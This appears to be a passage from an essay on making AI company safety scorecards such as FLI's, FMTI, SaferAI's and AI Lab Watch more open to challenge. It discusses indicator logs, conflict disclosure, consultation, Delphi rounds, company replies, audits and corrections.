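Detail about a score also doesn't help much if readers can't tell what the number means. Readers of AI Lab Watch can click on any cell to see the details behind its score, but one reader of Stein-Perlman's announcement called the percentages guesswork and asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. SaferAI at least defines its seven steps in words.

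### A record of what was left out

A scorecard's agenda may show most clearly in the indicators that its publisher rejected, which readers usually don't see. A log of rejected indicators would list each one, who proposed it and why the publisher turned it down.

Stelling and colleagues make a similar demand of AI companies, complaining that they revise their safety frameworks without change logs, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise. Unlogged changes to scorecards are just as hard to judge. SaferAI explains why it now reads only the frameworks, but it also describes its method in its paper as fixed over time, even though the wording of its criterion on risk tolerance has changed.

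The Global Index on Responsible AI, which ranks countries, comes close to showing its omissions. Adeleke and colleagues include a table that matches their indicators to UNESCO's principles and policy areas for AI ethics. Two policy areas, health and international cooperation, have a dash instead of an indicator, but the table doesn't give the reason.

For FMTI's 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues showed how the old indicators became the new ones and gave reasons for the main kinds of change. They merged, for example, separate sets of questions on risks, limitations and trustworthiness. Critics of the first edition had complained that it split single subjects into several questions, and this may have prompted the merger. But in explaining the changes, the team mentions what it learned from companies and other users of the index, not the critics. A log of who asked for each change would show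 whether the critics influenced this one.

Keeping a log from the first day takes little effort, but reconstructing one later takes a lot. The log can't include an indicator that nobody thought of, and a publisher could quietly leave out an embarrassing one. Letting outsiders add their own proposals to it reduces both problems.

### Money and connections

In October 2025, two months before FMTI's third edition came out, one of its lead authors, Kevin Klyman, started a job at Google, which the index grades. Wan and colleagues disclose this on the first page. They add that the team had finalised all scores before he started, that he had no further part in the project, and that Rishi Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions.

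This is a good disclosure because it gives a date, says what the team did about the conflict, and lets readers ask further questions. Bommasani is one of the paper's authors, so the review was independent of Klyman but not of the team. The paper's timeline places "finalized scoring" between September and December, in a stage that included writing and releasing the paper. Google's score could therefore have been final by October, but the timeline doesn't confirm it.

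A full disclosure would cover the publisher, its funders, its graders and its advisers, and list any jobs, paid advisory work or shares that connect them to a graded company. It should appear beside the score it affects, since few people read footnotes.

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had some people advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who would earn more if the guess was too high exaggerated more when they had to disclose that incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Keeping someone with a serious conflict of interest away from the score is safer than relying on disclosure.

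### Weights that readers can change

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, part of its AI Index project, compares countries and lets users change how much each factor counts. An AI safety scorecard could do the same for companies, so that readers who disagree with the publisher's priorities could apply their own. Building such a tool takes little work once the scores are in a data file.

How much readers can reweight a scorecard depends on how finely the publisher reports its scores. A reader can drop any of FMTI's 100 indicators. With the Future of Life Institute's domain grades, a reader who objects to the indicator for endorsing the Superintelligence Statement can remove it only by also dropping the other nine Information Sharing indicators, such as whether a company publishes its system prompts.

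Adjustable weights also don't let readers change the list of indicators. A reader who cares about the people who label training data could move every slider on an FLI tool and learn nothing about those workers, because FLI has no indicator about them. A publisher could use the sliders to avoid criticism of its list by telling critics to choose their own weights.

Companies could also search for weights that improve their ranking. Alibaba Cloud, for example, could advertise that it beats Meta on FLI's grades under weights that favour Current Harms. The publisher can make such claims less misleading by showing how often each company outranks the others across many sets of weights, as a sensitivity analysis does.

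### Letting other people help choose the indicators

Readers can reweight only the indicators on the list, so the choice of indicators is the most important one to open up. Some older indices of companies involve a wide group in that choice. The Access to Medicine Index, for example, ranks 20 large drug companies on how well they make their products available in poorer countries. Between editions, its publisher, a Dutch foundation that takes no money from the drug companies, consults governments, the World Health Organization, campaign groups, researchers, investors and the companies themselves. A committee of outside experts advises the foundation, which publishes the revised method before collecting the companies' data.

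Before its 2020 edition, Ranking Digital Rights, the privacy and free-expression index, published draft indicators for comment and tested some of them on companies. Testing is useful because people can agree on an indicator in principle and then find that no company publishes the evidence for it.

Both publishers had an advantage over the makers of AI scorecards, because people who argue about access to medicine mostly agree that poor patients should get more of it. In AI safety, people disagree about whether a scorecard should cover human extinction at all. A committee might settle this by including everyone's favourite indicators, but that would produce a long list that measures no clearly defined concept. It may be more honest to publish two lists, each with its own scores.

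Wan and colleagues drafted FMTI's 2025 indicators between January and March, sent them to its advisory board and other researchers for review in March and April, and then asked companies to take part. Outside experts therefore had a say before the companies saw the new list. But a scorecard's publisher usually picks the members of its advisory board and can ignore their advice, so readers need to see what the board recommended and what the publisher did about it.

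### How consultation can hand the choice to the companies

Graded companies have more reason than anyone else to answer a consultation, and more staff to do it. Suppose 50 respondents comment on a publisher's proposed indicator on independent audits. Thirty are companies and their trade groups, and 27 of them oppose it. Of the other 20, who have no stake in the grades, 17 support it and three oppose it. Overall, 60% of respondents oppose the indicator, although 85% of those with no stake support it.

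Companies' views can also influence a scorecard without a formal vote. Wan and colleagues say they made two of their 2025 changes "based in part on dialogue with companies". Both changes made points easier to earn. One gives credit to a company that lacks some information but names who holds it. The other asks for a company's five largest data sources of each type instead of every source, as before.

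The team had a sensible reason for the second change, since companies had disclosed nothing under the old questions. But the rule ranks sources by volume, and a small source can matter a great deal. A collection of pirated books might not make the top five but could still cost a company a large sum in court. Anthropic settled a copyright case brought by authors for $1.5 billion.

The team made other questions stricter in the same revision, and companies still did worst on training data and other inputs, so the companies did not take over the index. A publisher can use companies' knowledge by asking them whether a question is clear and whether they could answer it, while letting others decide whether to ask it. It should also publish the replies so that readers can see what each company asked for.

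### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect experts' judgments without letting the most senior or talkative ones dominate. To choose indicators this way, an organiser would:

1. Send a panel a long list of candidates and a rule for keeping them, such as support from 75% of the panel.
2. Have each expert rate every candidate alone and give reasons.
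3. Return the results and the reasons to the panel without names.
4. Let the experts revise their ratings, and repeat until the answers stop moving much.

Suppose 11 of 20 experts (55%) want an indicator that counts near misses. Several opponents explain in their comments that they object only because companies define a near miss differently. The organiser rewrites the indicator so that companies must also publish their definition, and 16 experts (80%) support it in the second round. With only one vote, the panel would have rejected a useful idea because of its wording.

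The choice of panel can still decide the result. Suppose 90% of researchers who work on extreme risks support an indicator on strategy against extinction, but 40% of those who work on present harms do. On a panel with 16 of the first group and four of the second, about 80% would support the indicator and it would pass. With ten of each, support would be 65% and it would fail. The organiser should therefore publish the panel's membership and how each group voted.

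The rounds take months, and busy experts tend to drop out. Those who stay may move towards the majority because they are tired of arguing. None of the four main scorecards describes using the method. SaferAI comes closest, noting that many of its criteria match practices that won broad support in a 2023 survey of experts by Schuett and colleagues. But people answering a survey have no chance to hear each other's reasons and reconsider.

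### Company replies

FMTI's reply period has the best-documented effect of the measures that let outsiders change a score. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their provisional scores, AI21 Labs gained 19 points, the most of any company, and finished with 66. The average gain of 9.7 points was larger than the final six-point gap between Google and OpenAI, so a company could easily have dropped a place by not replying.

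Replies therefore favour companies with time to write them, as well as companies with a good case. Handling them also took FMTI about two months of e-mails and meetings. A publisher can limit the unfairness by accepting only evidence that is public or that the company agrees to publish, and by applying any new reading of an indicator to every company, including those that never replied. FMTI changed a few scores to keep its standard consistent across companies.

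Readers also need to see the provisional score, the company's argument and the final score for each disputed indicator. With only the average gain, they can't tell whether scores rose because the publisher corrected a mistake, the company disclosed something new, or the publisher gave in to pressure.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) surveys companies before grading, but its description of the grading process mentions no chance for them to respond to draft grades. Without that step, reviewers are protected from lobbying, but a factual mistake on a grading sheet can affect the final grade. FLI could let companies check the evidence before reviewers see it, without showing them any grades.

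### Corrections, audits and rivals

Publishing the evidence helps readers find the mistakes that remain after publication. One of the Future of Life Institute's grading sheets lists DeepSeek's model as V4, and another lists it as V3.2. The second sheet concerns what company leaders say about extreme risks, so the discrepancy probably did no harm there. On a sheet about test results, a similar discrepancy could mean that reviewers graded the wrong model.

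FLI gives two e-mail addresses for suggestions. A proper corrections policy would also say who decides, how soon, and whether the publisher will recalculate the grades. It would require a dated public list of errors, including those that turned out not to matter. But corrections stop when the publisher stops maintaining the scorecard. Stein-Perlman wrote that he might return to AI Lab Watch or hand it to someone else, but until then nobody is responsible for fixing it.

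A statistical audit checks the calculations and tests how far the results depend on the method. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has audited other publishers' indices, including the Global Innovation Index. An auditor could see FLI's individual reviewer grades in confidence, confirm that they produce the published averages, and report how far the reviewers disagreed. This would catch an employee who changed a reviewer's grade, which no outsider can detect now.

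An audit costs money and requires someone who had no part in designing the index. It can also reassure people too much. An auditor could confirm every calculation in a scorecard that measures the wrong things, and checking the calculations wouldn't show whether someone had altered the evidence before the graders saw it.

If a publisher refuses to change a choice, its critics can build a rival scorecard. This is the most complete form of challenge, but it also takes the most work. The 2025 FMTI, for example, took its team a year. Sharing evidence, as SaferAI did with FLI, greatly reduces the work, but any errors in that evidence can then affect both scorecards.

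### The four scorecards compared

The table sets out what the four publishers' own documents show.

| Measure | FLI | FMTI | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for indicators | A paragraph for each | Reasons and research cited for each group | Derived from a published risk-management scheme | A short statement for each category |
| Basis for scores | Evidence for each indicator, one grade per domain | Score and disclosure for each indicator | Score, quotations and reasoning for each criterion | Details behind each cell |
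| Record of changes to the list | Names the two additions in 2026 | Maps old indicators to new ones | Explains its narrower scope | Author rebuilt the scorecard in 2025 |
| Conflicts | Says reviewers have none; omits its own link to the Superintelligence Statement from that indicator's definition | Discloses an author's move to Google | Discloses its work on G42's framework | Author states his own concerns |
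| Weights | Equal domains, reviewers' discretion within them | Every indicator counts equally | Published for each criterion | Published for each category |
| Outside input on indicators | Invites suggestions by e-mail | Advisory board and other researchers | No consultation described | Informal advice and public comments |
| Company replies | Survey before grading | Replies to provisional scores | None described | Public comments after release |

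FMTI is the most open to challenge, and SaferAI is the most transparent. FLI publishes a great deal of evidence but little about how it turns that evidence into grades. None of the three mentions an independent statistical audit when describing its methods.

### An order of work for a new scorecard

The order matters because a publisher that has already seen the scores can pick indicators and weights to suit them. A one-person project could skip the expert rounds and the audit and still do most of the rest.

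1. State what the scorecard is meant to measure, who pays for it, what connections its makers have to the companies, and who has the final say.
2. Publish a draft list of indicators with a reason for each, and start the log of rejected ones.
3. Invite comments from companies, researchers, campaigners and users, and publish them with answers. Use Delphi rounds for the indicators that remain in dispute.
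4. Try the list on a few very different companies, such as a large one that hosts its models and a small one that releases weights.
5. Fix the indicators, weights and scoring rules before collecting the rest of the evidence.
6. Score each indicator with a quotation and a reason, send companies their provisional scores, and record every change.
7. Give an outside auditor the full data, including any confidential grades.
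8. Publish the data with adjustable weights, a list of corrections and a date for the next revision.
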